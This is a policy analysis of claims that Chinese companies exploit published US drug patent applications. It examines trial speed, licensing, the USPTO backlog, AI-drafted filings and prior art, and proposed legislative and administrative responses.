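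Gimenez, Kolchinsky and Cameron all say that Chinese companies can produce early human data two to five times faster, but they disagree about why. Gimenez blames weak ethical rules, and says that Western companies run trials in military hospitals and in Xinjiang, where credible consent barely exists. Kolchinsky and Cameron credit patient numbers, labor costs and better regulation. They argue that the widely quoted figure of 50–70% of consent forms going unsigned by patients comes mainly from studies of routine care, not from registered drug trials. If Gimenez is right, the FDA has grounds to reject some of the data, but an American start-up loses the same amount of time whichever explanation is correct.

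Li's observations allow a rough estimate for the example drug. On his visit to Shanghai and Suzhou, he found that programs commonly went from their start to registration for human trials within 18 months. A Chinese company that took 18 months, starting when the application became public in July 2027, would be ready to register in January 2029. Li estimates that work before human trials can go 100% to 200% faster in China than in the West, so the same work would take a Western company 36 to 54 months. If the US company began that work when it filed in January 2026, it would be ready between January 2029 and July 2030. The Chinese company would therefore be ready at the same time as the US company or up to 18 months earlier.

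That estimate favors the follower, because a company that files on a molecule has already done some of the work. Li was also reporting impressions from one trip, and he said the speed depended on how new the target was. Even so, the estimate suggests that a follower can plausibly catch up by the first human trial.

Chinese companies also use AI in drug research. PitchBook reports that Chinese entities filed about six times as many generative AI patents as American entities from 2014 to 2023. Western companies pay for this expertise. Sanofi, for example, has an agreement with Earendil Labs to develop antibodies with AI. None of this shows that anyone has used AI to find a US application and copy the drug it describes.

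### Approval in China and sales in the United States

Banks warns that Chinese companies can win regulatory approval first. Most of the evidence on Chinese speed concerns approval to test a drug in people, which is a separate decision from approval to sell it.

A company with permission to sell a drug in China also needs separate FDA approval to sell it in the United States. Kolchinsky and Cameron explain that the FDA wants the final trials to include patients who resemble the US population and receive comparable care. Companies therefore run most of those trials outside China, where they lose much of their advantage in speed and cost.

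Cancer drug approvals show how separate the US and Chinese markets still are. RAPS's *China outpaces the US in cancer approvals, lags behind on first approvals* reports that the FDA approved 30 drugs of a new type before any other regulator in the world, compared with six for China's NMPA. The NMPA later approved 13 of the FDA's 30, but the FDA has approved none of the NMPA's six. A Chinese approval can still help a company's reputation, and the consultancy Alacrita (2025) suggests that companies can use one to support later applications elsewhere.

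An American company could lose sales in China if a rival entered the market first. Kolchinsky and Cameron call that market small and say that the United States provides over 70% of the industry's global profits. But the Chinese market is growing. In 2015, the whole market for innovative drugs there was worth 66 billion yuan. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) reports that by 2024 the Chinese government was spending more than 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) a year on new drugs whose prices it had negotiated.

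The greater danger to an American start-up probably comes from licensing. A Chinese company with good early results can sell the Western rights to a large drugmaker, which then pays for the American trials. The Chinese company doesn't need to win approval anywhere to do this, and the start-up loses a possible buyer, perhaps before its own first trial ends. Kolchinsky and Cameron oppose restrictions on China, yet they write that taking twice as long as a Chinese competitor to get early data can turn a profitable investment into one with no return. This supports Banks's concern about research spending better than anything in his letter.

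A few Chinese companies do sell directly to Americans. Gimenez cites BeOne, formerly BeiGene, whose blood cancer drug Brukinsa had worldwide sales of more than $4 billion in 2025 and won the largest share of new US patients. Brukinsa acts on the same protein as Imbruvica, an older American drug, so BeOne was a fast follower. But it reached the US market years after Imbruvica and succeeded by persuading doctors that its drug was better.

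### Drugs that Chinese companies originate

Gottlieb wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were in most cases neither discovering new targets nor designing truly novel compounds. Counts of new drug programs suggest that this is becoming less true. L.E.K. Consulting's *The New Geography of Biopharma Innovation* examined about 3,800 drug programs that entered phase 1, the first stage of human trials, between 2021 and 2025. It classed about 520 as innovative because the drug was the first to enter trials against its target or combination of targets. American companies originated about 240 of these and Chinese companies about 160. Among American, Chinese and European programs, China's share rose from about 10% in 2021 to 40% in 2025.

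The count measures who reached human trials first, which is not always who had the idea. Antengene's CD24 antibody seems to qualify as innovative because the company calls it the first of its kind to enter cancer trials, but the target came from Stanford. Some of the other 160 could also have begun with an American paper or patent application. About 37% of the Chinese programs aim at more than one target, so some may qualify by combining targets that other companies had tested separately.

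By the same figures, fast following looks common. About six in seven phase 1 programs worldwide were not innovative by this definition, and L.E.K. found that the innovative share of Chinese programs is now close to the American share. If following a known target counts as appropriation, most of the American industry does it too.

Barwick and her colleagues reached a similar conclusion about China's progress from different data. They scored the novelty of clinical trials from 2010 to 2024 in three ways and found that highly novel Chinese trials had grown by 49% to 123% relative to the US benchmark. Domestic companies accounted for 88% of the increase in private-sector trials after 2015.

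The economists credit a change in public insurance more than anything else. From 2016, the government began to cover expensive new drugs if the makers cut their prices, typically by 50% to 60%. Sales volumes rose so much that revenue doubled on average, and for cancer drugs it rose by 500%. To test this explanation, they compared 332 categories of disease. Trials increased most where the insurance program added the most drugs, and did not increase after 2015 in categories where it added none.

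Barwick and colleagues attribute 43% of the growth in cancer trials to this reform and 24% to scientific knowledge and returning researchers. In their study, faster trial review explains little of the growth, raising the number of trials by only about 8%, although Banks presents rapid approval as what makes Chinese competition dangerous. The study doesn't rule out copying, because a larger market makes any new drug more profitable, including one based on an American application.

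Western companies have responded by buying rights to Chinese drugs. In 2025, Chinese companies were the sellers in 48% of drug licensing deals worth $50 million or more, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Calls to Restrict American Investment in China's Biotechnology Companies*. The research company Evaluate expects Chinese drugs to make up more than two-thirds of deal value in 2026. But the headline totals overstate what Chinese companies receive. Kolchinsky and Cameron calculate that buyers paid only $5.6 billion upfront on 2025 deals worth about $136 billion. The rest depends on later success, and Kolchinsky and Cameron, who are investors, usually expect about a fifth of such payments to be made.

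A buyer also has a strong reason to check the patents, because a drug that infringes an American company's claims is worth much less in the United States. Heavy licensing of Chinese drugs therefore suggests that many of them are different enough from patented American drugs to sell, whatever inspired them.

Companies can also choose the same target independently. They read the same journals, attend the same conferences and see the same trial results. Because applications stay secret for 18 months, two companies may work on the same target for more than a year without knowing about each other. Li found a Chinese competitor for every target, which independent choice would explain as well as copying would.

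### RA Capital's argument against protectionism

Peter Kolchinsky and Tess Cameron of RA Capital, an American life sciences investment firm, argued in their May 2026 article against proposals to ban Chinese trial data, the licensing of Chinese drugs and the use of Chinese contractors. They predict that such bans would lead to "Eurowashing", in which a Chinese company would run its early trials in Australia and China, then license the drug to a European company. The European company would manufacture the drug at home, run its own trials and add American patients near the end. Its application to the FDA would contain no Chinese data, and Americans would still buy the drug, but the profits would go to Europe.

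They also reject the claim that fast following is theft. They write that Chinese companies read papers and patent applications "just like everyone else in the world" and that US courts would block a molecule that came too close to an American company's patent. If the molecule falls outside the patent, the company is competing in the way the system was designed to allow.

This describes the law accurately, but it gives a start-up limited comfort, because a court can protect only what the company claimed, and a company cannot claim a target. Kolchinsky and Cameron themselves call the amount of fast-follower competition for an exciting drug "beyond our wildest expectations from only five years ago". They see this as a reason to speed up American research.

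RA Capital has money at stake. Kolchinsky and Cameron disclose that the firm has more than 200 portfolio companies, mostly American. Dogum (2026), in *What The China Biotech Debate Reveals About U.S. Drug Discovery*, reports that 12 of them focus on drugs licensed from China. At a debate in Massachusetts, Kolchinsky said that if licensing were banned, the firm would not put the same money into American discoveries instead.

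His opponent there was Jason Kelly, chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks and former chair of the national security commission. Kelly argued that whoever controls drug discovery decides where the jobs and expertise go, and that the United States can control access to its market. In Axios' *Biopharma divides over China response* (2026), Jacob Becraft of Strand Therapeutics complained that money flowing to China leaves advanced American technologies short of capital. PhRMA, the drug industry's main lobby group, took Kolchinsky's side. The dispute was about licensing, investment and laboratories, and nobody Axios quoted raised the publication of patent applications, although the article came out the same week as Banks's letter.

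### Chinese responses

Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese drug company appears to have publicly answered Banks's letter. He named no company, so none had an obvious reason to reply. IANS's report on the letter mentions denials from Beijing, but those concern broader American accusations.

Zhu Yi, chairman of Sichuan Biokin Pharmaceutical, compared a partnership with a multinational drugmaker to "having a personal tutor" who shows you how to build a global business. Gimenez quoted this to Congress as a warning that Chinese companies will eventually stop needing American partners. Zhu was describing what a company learns from a willing partner, which involves neither patent mining nor theft.

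Cohen (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that what he called the "IP Theft narrative" overlooks China's emergence as an innovator that licenses its own technology abroad. Chinese companies that earn money from licensing need strong patents themselves, because a foreign buyer will pay little for a drug that anyone can copy.

### Reading and stealing

Sen. Jim Banks's office says in its announcement that Chinese companies scrape applications to "accelerate the theft of American intellectual property". That wording combines several kinds of conduct the law treats differently.

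| Conduct | Usual legal position | Example from these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a published application or paper | Lawful | The 2019 paper on CD24 |
| Using public clues to invent and patent a different drug | Lawful | The fund where Farmer worked |
| Selling a drug that someone else's patent covers | Infringement, where that patent is in force | None |
| Passing on a client's unpublished results without permission | Breach of confidence, and often trade secret theft | Gimenez's allegation about Chinese CROs, with no named case |

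Companies do make specific accusations of trade secret theft. AllMind's *High-flying Revolution Medicines threatens to sue a cancer drug competitor* describes a dispute over a drug that the competitor had licensed from China. Revolution Medicines alleges that a third party misappropriated its trade secrets. If the allegation is true, the information was not in a published patent application, because published information cannot be a trade secret.

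Gimenez's concern about contractors is more serious than his point about public blueprints, because a leak could reveal what an application leaves out. Kolchinsky and Cameron accept that some Chinese CROs face accusations of this kind, and add that biotechs have accused Western ones too. They say companies already keep their most sensitive unpatented work in-house or give it to contractors they trust, even when this costs more. In the example, a dishonest contractor could tell a rival in 2026 which of the 120 compounds the US company preferred. The rival would then be up to 18 months ahead of competitors who waited for the application to be published in July 2027.

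## Machine-written applications and the load on patent offices

Banks also complains that low-quality, AI-generated applications add to the USPTO's backlog. The backlog is very large, but the available evidence suggests that a shortage of examiner time contributes more to it than machine-written applications do.

### How a filing uses examiner time

An examiner reads the application, works out what each claim covers, searches earlier patents and papers, and writes a first response, called a first office action. The applicant usually amends the claims or argues back, and the examiner has to answer again. After a final rejection, the applicant can pay for another round through a request for continued examination (RCE).

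At the March 2026 hearing where Squires testified, the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, said examiners have 17 or 18 hours for each application. At 18 hours each, 10,000 extra applications would take 180,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 examiners. The patent office had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal 2024, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The extra applications would occupy a little over 1% of them.

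Bad applications can take longer to examine than good ones. Examiners told GAO that many applicants first file applications "so broad they obscure the purported invention" and then submit long, complicated amendments, according to Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025). They also said it was generally hard to get more time. Applicants did this before AI, but a language model makes both the broad drafts and the long amendments easier to write.

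Fees limit the volume of applications. A large company pays about $2,000 in basic fees per application, so 10,000 would cost it $20 million before any legal bills. Small businesses and some individuals get discounts of 60% or 80%, which gives a mass filer a reason to lie about its size. Squires (2026), in *Statement of John A. Squires*, described a fraud unit, created in 2025, that looks for false claims to these discounts and for forged signatures. The unit also handles people who file large numbers of spurious applications without paying or intending to pursue a patent. He called processing these applications a significant waste of resources, but he gave no number and did not connect them with AI or China. Examiners don't normally take up an application until the applicant has paid, so most of the wasted work is probably clerical.

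### The size of the backlog

The backlog usually means the number of new utility, plant and reissue applications waiting for a first office action, which USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* calls the unexamined inventory. It includes follow-on applications based on earlier ones, but not applications that an examiner has answered without making a final decision. With the latter included, the total was over 1.24 million in June 2026, according to *The Risks And Rewards Of 3 Patent Review Pilot Programs* (Gass, 2026).

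Squires gave the first two figures below in his first public speech as director, according to IPWatchdog's *Squires Emphasizes AI, Dubs Inherited Backlog ‘An Absolute Dumpster Fire’*. The later ones come from his testimony, a USPTO press release, Gass, and GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published on 5 November 2026.

| Date | Unexamined applications |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 576,103 |
| January 2025 | 837,928 |
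| End of September 2025 | 788,229 |
| 6 April 2026 | 776,995 |
| June 2026 | More than 757,000 |
| August 2026 | About 756,000 |

The August count is about 10% below the peak. Squires had told Congress he aimed for about 688,000 by the end of September 2026. The agency had cleared about 21,000 since early April and would have had to clear another 68,000 in a few weeks, so it almost certainly missed the target. Its longer-term goal is to get below 599,000, which GAO thinks is unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

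Applicants filed about 475,000 new applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 2% more than the year before. GAO counted about 527,000 for fiscal 2024, evidently using a broader definition. In April 2026 the USPTO announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had issued more first actions than it had received new applications so far that fiscal year. But GAO found that the average wait for a final decision grew by 11% between January 2025 and August 2026.

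### How much of the backlog AI could explain

Between 2020 and January 2025, the backlog grew by 261,825 applications while annual filings fell by more than 8,000, according to Mondaq's *Director Squires Revamps The Workings Of The U.S. Patent Office*. A surge in machine-written applications would have raised filings. Longer applications could have slowed examiners without changing the number of filings, but the loss of examiners is a simpler explanation. According to GAO, the share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025.

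Delays this long also predate generative AI. When the USPTO misses certain deadlines, such as 14 months for a first action, it has to extend the patent to compensate. Crouch (2026), in *PTA Keeps Score*, tracked the average extension on newly issued patents. It was around 320 days in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out. It fell to about 120 in mid-2021, partly because filings slowed during the pandemic, then rose to 296 by December 2025. The measure also lags, since a patent issued in late 2025 was typically filed two years or more earlier, when few applicants could have relied heavily on AI.

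Neither Banks nor Squires says what share of applications AI wrote or what share came from Chinese companies using AI. The USPTO could not look this up, because applicants generally don't have to say whether they used AI to draft a document. Researchers could search for changes in wording over time, but patent language is formulaic, and attorneys use AI to write up real inventions too. A better warning sign would be a growing number of filers who submit hundreds of applications under one or two inventors' names and abandon most of them after the first office action.

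Counts of filings from China don't settle the question either. New Kerala's *US Bill Targets Chinese Patent Threats in Tech War* (2026), an article about a bill to keep some Chinese companies from getting US patents, puts these filings at a record 49,000 in 2024. That is roughly a tenth of all new US applications, but it covers every technology and includes serious inventions as well as any junk.

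The best precedent for Banks's worry comes from trademarks. Squires testified that the USPTO began to see an increase in suspicious trademark filings from China in 2018. The agency has since invalidated tens of thousands of applications and registrations for breaking its rules, though he did not say how many were Chinese. Trademark applications are cheap and need no technical description. Patent applications used to be much harder to file in bulk because they require one, but AI has largely removed that obstacle.

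### Machine-made text as prior art

Text written by software can prevent an inventor from getting a patent even if nobody files that text as a patent application. Suppose someone uses ordinary chemistry software to list all 9,000 molecules in the hypothetical claim from earlier sections, and posts the list online in August 2027. Two years later, the US company discovers that one of the 8,880 molecules it never made is much safer than the rest. It may no longer be able to patent that molecule separately, because someone else has already published it.

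In the United States, the list would defeat the patent's novelty only if a skilled chemist could have made the molecule using the list and existing knowledge. The chemist probably could, because the molecule is a close relative of 120 compounds whose preparation the company has already published. China's novelty test would leave the company in a similar position.

The same list would stop a Chinese competitor from patenting any of those molecules, so an American company could post one deliberately to prevent derivative patents on its drug. Companies have long published inventions defensively, and software makes doing so almost free. But the company would give up its own chance to patent those molecules later, and the list would not stop a rival from selling a molecule that falls outside the original claim.

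In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, a project that used a computer to recombine text from patents and published the results to keep ideas out of private hands. Much of the output was nonsense, which makes it weak prior art. Current models can write far more plausible chemistry. In 2024 the USPTO asked for comments on AI and prior art, including whether the law requires prior art to have a human author. The statute refers to printed publications without specifying who must write them.

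Published low-quality applications also add to the prior art, even if examiners later reject them. The main source is probably applications filed abroad. China received about 1.8 million applications for invention patents in 2024, according to WIPO, about three times the US number. Examiners everywhere have to search them, so poor applications filed only in China can take up American examiners' time.

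### Naming a person as the inventor

Under US law, only a natural person can be an inventor. The federal appeals court for patents confirmed this in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*, after Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor on two applications. The USPTO revised its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same inventorship test whether or not the inventor used AI. A person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

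The requirement that inventors be human prevents an applicant from naming software as the inventor, which hardly any company wants to do. It is much less effective against an applicant who names an employee instead. Each inventor has to sign a declaration, and a deliberate lie in it is a crime, but examiners ordinarily accept the names they receive and don't see the prompts or the model's output. If software proposes 1,000 molecules and a chemist picks one, the chemist can sign the declaration.

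Nobody yet knows whether picking it counts as conceiving it. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) notes that the guidance binds examiners but not the courts or the agency's own appeal board, and that the appeals court has not decided how much a person must contribute when AI does most of the analysis. A company could therefore get a patent and lose it years later if a defendant in a lawsuit obtained its records. That might help an American company fight a particular derivative patent, but it would not reduce the backlog, because the examiner would already have spent the 18 hours.

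### What the USPTO has tried

The agency's most direct experiment was the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program, known as ASAP!, which began in October 2025. According to USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program*, an AI tool compared an application's text and technical classification with US and foreign patent documents before an examiner took up the application. The agency then sent the applicant up to ten of the closest matches, in order of relevance. The applicant could ignore them, amend the claims, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and get some fees back.

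The USPTO's ASAP! Search Pilot might have saved examiners the work of rejecting some applications by showing applicants early that their inventions were not new, but few applicants took part. The USPTO planned for at least 1,600 applications, then doubled the target and waived the fee, which had been $450 for a large company. By 16 April 2026 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The agency extended the deadline from April to 1 June because it needed more information to judge the program (USPTO (2026)). The pilot has since closed, and its web page describes how the agency would evaluate it but gives no results.

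In an unverified comment under IPWatchdog's article, one anonymous attorney who took part in the program wrote that three of the ten documents were barely relevant and the other seven missed "by miles". A bigger problem for Banks's purposes is that participation was voluntary, and someone filing junk applications in bulk has little reason to ask for an early search.

In a second pilot, announced in April 2026, the USPTO selects the applications instead of relying on volunteers. It picks ones that already have search results from the international (PCT) stage and requires the applicant to choose whether to proceed, delay or abandon, according to Cavanaugh. This could clear out applications whose owners have lost interest, but it can't cover applications filed only in the United States.

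Issa, who is worried about long claim sets, told the hearing that an application that once had ten claims might now have thousands because of AI, and raised the idea of tiered fees. The USPTO already charges a large company $200 for each claim beyond 20, and $600 for each independent claim (one that stands on its own) beyond three. An application with 1,000 claims would therefore cost at least $196,000 extra. That should deter most applicants, so AI is more likely to produce applications with long descriptions and 20 claims than ones with a thousand claims. In October 2025 the agency also tried rewarding short applications by offering to examine up to 200 out of turn if they had one independent claim and no more than ten claims in total.

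### Whether AI search adds work

Examiners have had to use AI search tools on every application since July 2025. Squires credits the tools with bringing more foreign prior art into the record. By September 2026, more than 7,000 people at the agency were using Scout, its in-house language model, and another tool had summarized over 100,000 applications, according to FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*. The agency is also looking at software to draft office actions. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, thinks AI agents could shorten review to one year, partly by freeing examiners to talk to applicants by phone (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

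Nearly half of the examiners GAO questioned for its 2025 report were dissatisfied with their search tools, and GAO found that the AI tools then available prolonged examination. A tool that returns more documents gives the examiner more to read. Ten extra documents at 20 minutes each would take more than three of the 18 hours. The USPTO has since upgraded its tools, so the finding may be out of date, but the agency has not published comparable figures for the new ones.

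Some lawyers think the effect is visible in rejections. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO* describes an apparent surge in examiners combining five or more earlier documents to call an invention obvious, but calls the evidence anecdotal. An applicant has to answer such a rejection point by point, which can lead to another round.

RCEs have "ballooned", according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* in September 2026. But Law360 attributes this partly to the agency's success in cutting the backlog. When examiners issue more first actions, more applications reach the stage where an RCE is possible. New rules for examiners may also contribute. Datta and Shinbashi (2026) report that examiners must now meet 100% of their production goal, up from 95%, and need a supervisor's approval for a second interview with an applicant. Fewer interviews could easily lead to more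 written rounds, whether or not AI did the search.

### China's rules on abnormal filings

CNIPA has dealt with low-quality filing on a much larger scale. Local governments in China used to pay people to file patents, and many applicants filed whatever would earn the subsidy. CNIPA identified about 815,000 "abnormal" applications in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, so applicants didn't need generative AI to produce them in bulk. That year it told local governments to stop paying for applications and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025.

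The current rules on abnormal patent applications at China's patent office, CNIPA, took effect in January 2024. An application can count as abnormal if the applicant makes up data, files several near-copies of the same idea, or submits an invention that a computer generated mainly at random. CNIPA can tell the applicant to withdraw or explain the application, reject it, and take away fee discounts.

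American examiners have no equivalent category. Unless the fraud unit steps in, they have to search for prior art and reject a junk application on its merits. A rule like China's could save some of that time. It would not catch the derivative patents Banks describes, because a company that designs a molecule to avoid a competitor's claims, then makes and tests it, has not generated it at random.

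## What the Commerce Department and Congress can change

The "reform" Banks mentions in his letter could mean anything from hiring examiners to refusing Chinese companies US patents. Each option should be judged by whether it would stop a company in China from reading about a US invention and building on it. Almost none would, though several could help the American owner in other ways.

| Measure | Who can adopt it | Would it stop the reading? | Main cost or limit |
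|---|---|---|---|
| Faster examination | USPTO | No | Rivals learn the final claims sooner |
| Limits on downloads, or identity checks on readers | USPTO, within limits set by Congress | No, because other databases hold copies | American researchers lose access too |
| Advice on nonpublication | USPTO | Only until grant, for applicants who stay out of foreign patent offices | No patents in China, Europe or Japan |
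| Secrecy orders for drugs | Probably Congress | Yes, while the order lasts | No patent and no foreign filing |
| Ending or delaying automatic publication | Congress | Only until grant, and only for US-only filers | Weaker protection against rival patents |
| Refusing patents to listed Chinese companies | Congress | No | Possible retaliation against American owners |
| Disclosure of foreign ties | Congress | No | Paperwork for applicants |
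| Limits on Chinese trial data and licensing | Congress and several agencies | No | Fewer new drugs for American buyers |

### What the USPTO can do by itself

Squires can speed up examination without a new law, and he is already trying to. In the earlier example, the US company files its full application in January 2027 and gets its patent in May 2029. The agency's acting patents chief thinks AI agents could cut the wait to about a year. The company would then get its patent in January 2028, and the period when rivals can read the application but the owner cannot sue would shrink from 22 months to six.

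That would help against a company that copies the claimed molecule. It would also help a company designing a different molecule, which needs to know what the final claims cover and would find out 16 months sooner. Legal 500's *The Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free* (2026) describes a pending application as a free option because the owner can watch what competitors build and shape its claims accordingly. A quick grant ends that option unless the owner pays to keep a continuation pending (a follow-on application that seeks more claims from the same specification). The article expresses doubt that the agency will get down to one year across the board, but suggests that even two years would remove much of the option's value.

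Very fast examination could make an application public sooner, because the USPTO publishes the whole specification when it grants a patent. If the company had filed its full application in January 2026 without a provisional, a one-year examination would make the text public in January 2027, six months before the usual date.

In a USPTO announcement, Squires said that cutting the wait by one week adds about $35,000 to a US company's value on average. If each week added the same amount, cutting 16 months would add about $2.4 million, which is small compared with the cost of a drug's clinical trials.

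**Limits on downloads.** The agency could stop offering applications in bulk, slow down automated requests or make users prove who they are, but Congress has limited its freedom to do so. Section 122 of the patent statute requires publication, and section 41(i) requires the director to ensure full public access to patent information by automated means. Squires could probably change the format or speed of access, but he would probably need a new law to shut out readers by nationality.

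A Chinese company can also get most important drug applications from WIPO instead of the USPTO's website. It can get their chemical structures from SureChEMBL and, once the US company seeks a patent in China, a Chinese-language text from China's patent office, CNIPA. The USPTO can restrict access only to its own copy, and any approved user could pass that copy on.

Access limits might have some effect on applications filed only in the United States, because no foreign office publishes those. But a Chinese drug company could ask an American subsidiary, contractor or law firm to download them. Those who obey the rules, including American start-ups that monitor their competitors, would be most likely to lose access. China could restrict foreign access to its own patent data in return.

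A narrower option would be to publish the drawings of molecules but withhold the MOL files, which software can open directly. Software now reads most of these drawings correctly, so a rival would have only a few structures to fix, whereas ten years ago the lack of MOL files would have been a serious obstacle. Academic chemists and database companies would also have to make these corrections.

The USPTO already uses identity checks in some of its proceedings. According to IANS's *AI to power patent system overhaul*, Squires told Congress in March 2026 that the agency had tightened disclosure rules and blocked foreign sovereign actors from certain proceedings. Such rules can affect who challenges an American company's patent, but they don't affect who reads an application, because readers don't have to take part in a proceeding.

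**Advice to applicants.** The agency could explain the nonpublication request more prominently to universities and start-ups, some of which may not realize that they have to make it on the day they file. This would help an inventor who wants only a US patent. A company that needs patents abroad can't use the request, so the agency could instead advise it to claim the obvious substitutes for each chemical group before publication and to think carefully about which test results it needs to include.

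Lutnick also oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Its regulations exempt technology that appears in a published patent application. The department could try to narrow that exemption, but doing so would mainly burden American database companies and law firms, since readers in China could still get the text from WIPO.

### Secrecy orders and the 2012 proposal

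A secrecy order would keep an application away from Chinese readers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can suppress an invention whose disclosure would harm national security. According to PRIA's *USPTO Asks Comments on Secrecy and Export License Forms* (2026), when an interested agency finds that disclosure would be harmful, the USPTO withholds both publication and the patent for one year, and it can renew the order for up to a year at a time. It also holds back any international application from WIPO, so WIPO can't publish it either.

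Such an order could be worse for a drug company than having a competitor. The company would have no patent to enforce or license in any country. Because the order also forbids the company to disclose the invention, it would struggle to raise money, publish results or run ordinary clinical trials. If the government renewed an order on the example drug every year until 2036, the company would reach its planned launch date without a patent.

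The USPTO has considered secrecy orders for commercial inventions. At Congress's direction, it asked in a notice of 20 April 2012 whether the United States should withhold applications whose publication would be "detrimental to the nation's economic security". The agency said it had not taken a position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”* describes the aim as protecting new inventions from exploitation by foreign competitors. Banks has much the same aim, although the 2012 notice predates today's AI tools.

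The federation's commenter objected that economic security could cover every new invention, while the existing orders covered far fewer. At the end of fiscal 2011, 5,241 orders were in force. He also argued that inventors know the commercial importance of their work better than officials do and have the strongest reason to protect it. He therefore preferred the nonpublication request, which leaves the choice to the inventor.

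The objection to having officials decide which applications to suppress is persuasive, especially for drugs. They would have to choose before month 18, when the companies themselves rarely know which molecules will succeed. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The alternative of leaving the choice to inventors is less persuasive, because an inventor who needs a patent in China can't request nonpublication.

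The idea evidently went no further. Fourteen years later, the USPTO notice that PRIA summarizes still describes harm to national security as the test for a secrecy order.

The government also has power over foreign filing. An inventor generally needs a license before applying abroad for a patent on something invented in the United States, and a US application counts as a request for one. Refusing licenses for promising drugs would keep them out of WIPO's database, but it would also prevent their developers from seeking Chinese patents. The USPTO would still publish the US applications unless the inventor had requested secrecy or the government had ordered it.

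### Ending automatic publication

Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has proposed ending the automatic publication of patent applications. He introduced H.R. 5811, the *Restoring America's Leadership in Innovation Act of 2025*, in October 2025, well before Banks wrote his letter. Under section 10, the USPTO would publish an application before grant only if the applicant asked it to.

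Section 10 gives two reasons for the change. One is that automatic publication exposes American inventions to "theft or appropriation by foreign competitors". Banks makes the same complaint, except that his also involves AI. The other is that a published application becomes prior art and can block the inventor's own later application if the first one fails. This does happen, but the same prior art also stops rivals from patenting the invention.

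Massie's bill would change little for a drug company that wants patents abroad. It can't stop WIPO or CNIPA from publishing applications, so in the example a Chinese company could still read the PCT application in July 2027. To keep the molecule secret until the US patent issues in May 2029, the US company would have to give up the PCT application and its foreign patents. Applicants can already make that choice by requesting nonpublication.

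Section 10 would help applicants who haven't decided whether to file abroad and therefore don't qualify for nonpublication today. Under the bill, their applications would stay secret by default, and they would no longer risk losing a US application by forgetting to tell the USPTO about a foreign one. Some start-ups would benefit, but only until a foreign office published their application.

An application that stays secret and is never filed in China also can't stop a rival from patenting the same molecule there. Congress has further reason for caution because, in studies of the 1999 Act, earlier publication spread knowledge and reduced duplication, although smaller companies may have been hurt by it.

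Other parts of Massie's bill would affect the same dispute, not always in the American company's favor:

- **First to invent.** Section 3 would give a US patent to the first person to conceive an invention and work diligently on it, instead of the first to file. It would also restore a broader one-year grace period. Gimenez complained that the current rule forces start-ups to reveal their chemistry early, and this would ease that pressure in the United States. In China the first to file would still win, so a company that waited would put its Chinese patent at risk.
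- **Injunctions.** Section 12 would make courts presume that continued infringement causes the owner irreparable harm, even if the owner has no product on sale. That would suit a biotech whose drug is still in trials. It would not apply to a rival's molecule outside the claims.
- **Challenges to patents.** Section 4 would abolish two procedures for challenging a granted patent at the USPTO. An American company might want to use one of them against a rival's derivative patent, citing its own application as prior art. It would have to rely on a lawsuit or on reexamination, a more limited procedure that the bill keeps.

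The bill would also abolish the Patent Trial and Appeal Board and override several Supreme Court decisions. A much smaller bill would be enough if Congress only wanted to help drug companies keep secrets.

### Delaying publication only for drugs

Congress could write that smaller bill by keeping drug applications secret for longer, such as 60 months. No such bill appears to be pending, and the timetable would make one difficult to design.

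For the example drug, 60 months would end in January 2031. But the USPTO expects to grant the patent in May 2029, and the public must be able to read what a patent covers. Congress would have to postpone the patent as well, or let the owner enforce a patent that nobody else could read. Neither would appeal to a company trying to raise money. If Congress kept the usual publication at grant, publication would be delayed by only 22 months.

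WIPO would still publish the PCT application at 18 months. Changing that would require agreement among the treaty's members, including China. The United States agreed in 1994 to bring its publication rules closer to those of other countries, so a special rule for drugs would also reverse a position it has held for three decades.

A delay could help university inventors who never file abroad, but it would not hide anything they had already put in a paper, as Stanford's researchers did with CD24.

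### Refusing patents to listed Chinese companies

Other members of Congress want to restrict who can obtain a US patent. On 4 June 2026, Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced the *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026* (H.R. 9142; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Darrell Issa and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, co-sponsored it.

The USPTO could not grant patents to companies on the Treasury Department's list of Chinese military-industrial companies or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, or to companies whose communications equipment or services the Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk. The ban would also cover companies with certain ties to these, such as affiliates. Patents that these companies already hold would become unenforceable, and the companies could not use any fast-track examination.

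A listed company would keep ownership of its existing patents and could still file applications, which the USPTO would still examine. The president could suspend the ban on a company for up to 180 days at a time after finding that no essential security interest required the ban. He would have to send Congress a detailed report at least 30 days before the suspension.

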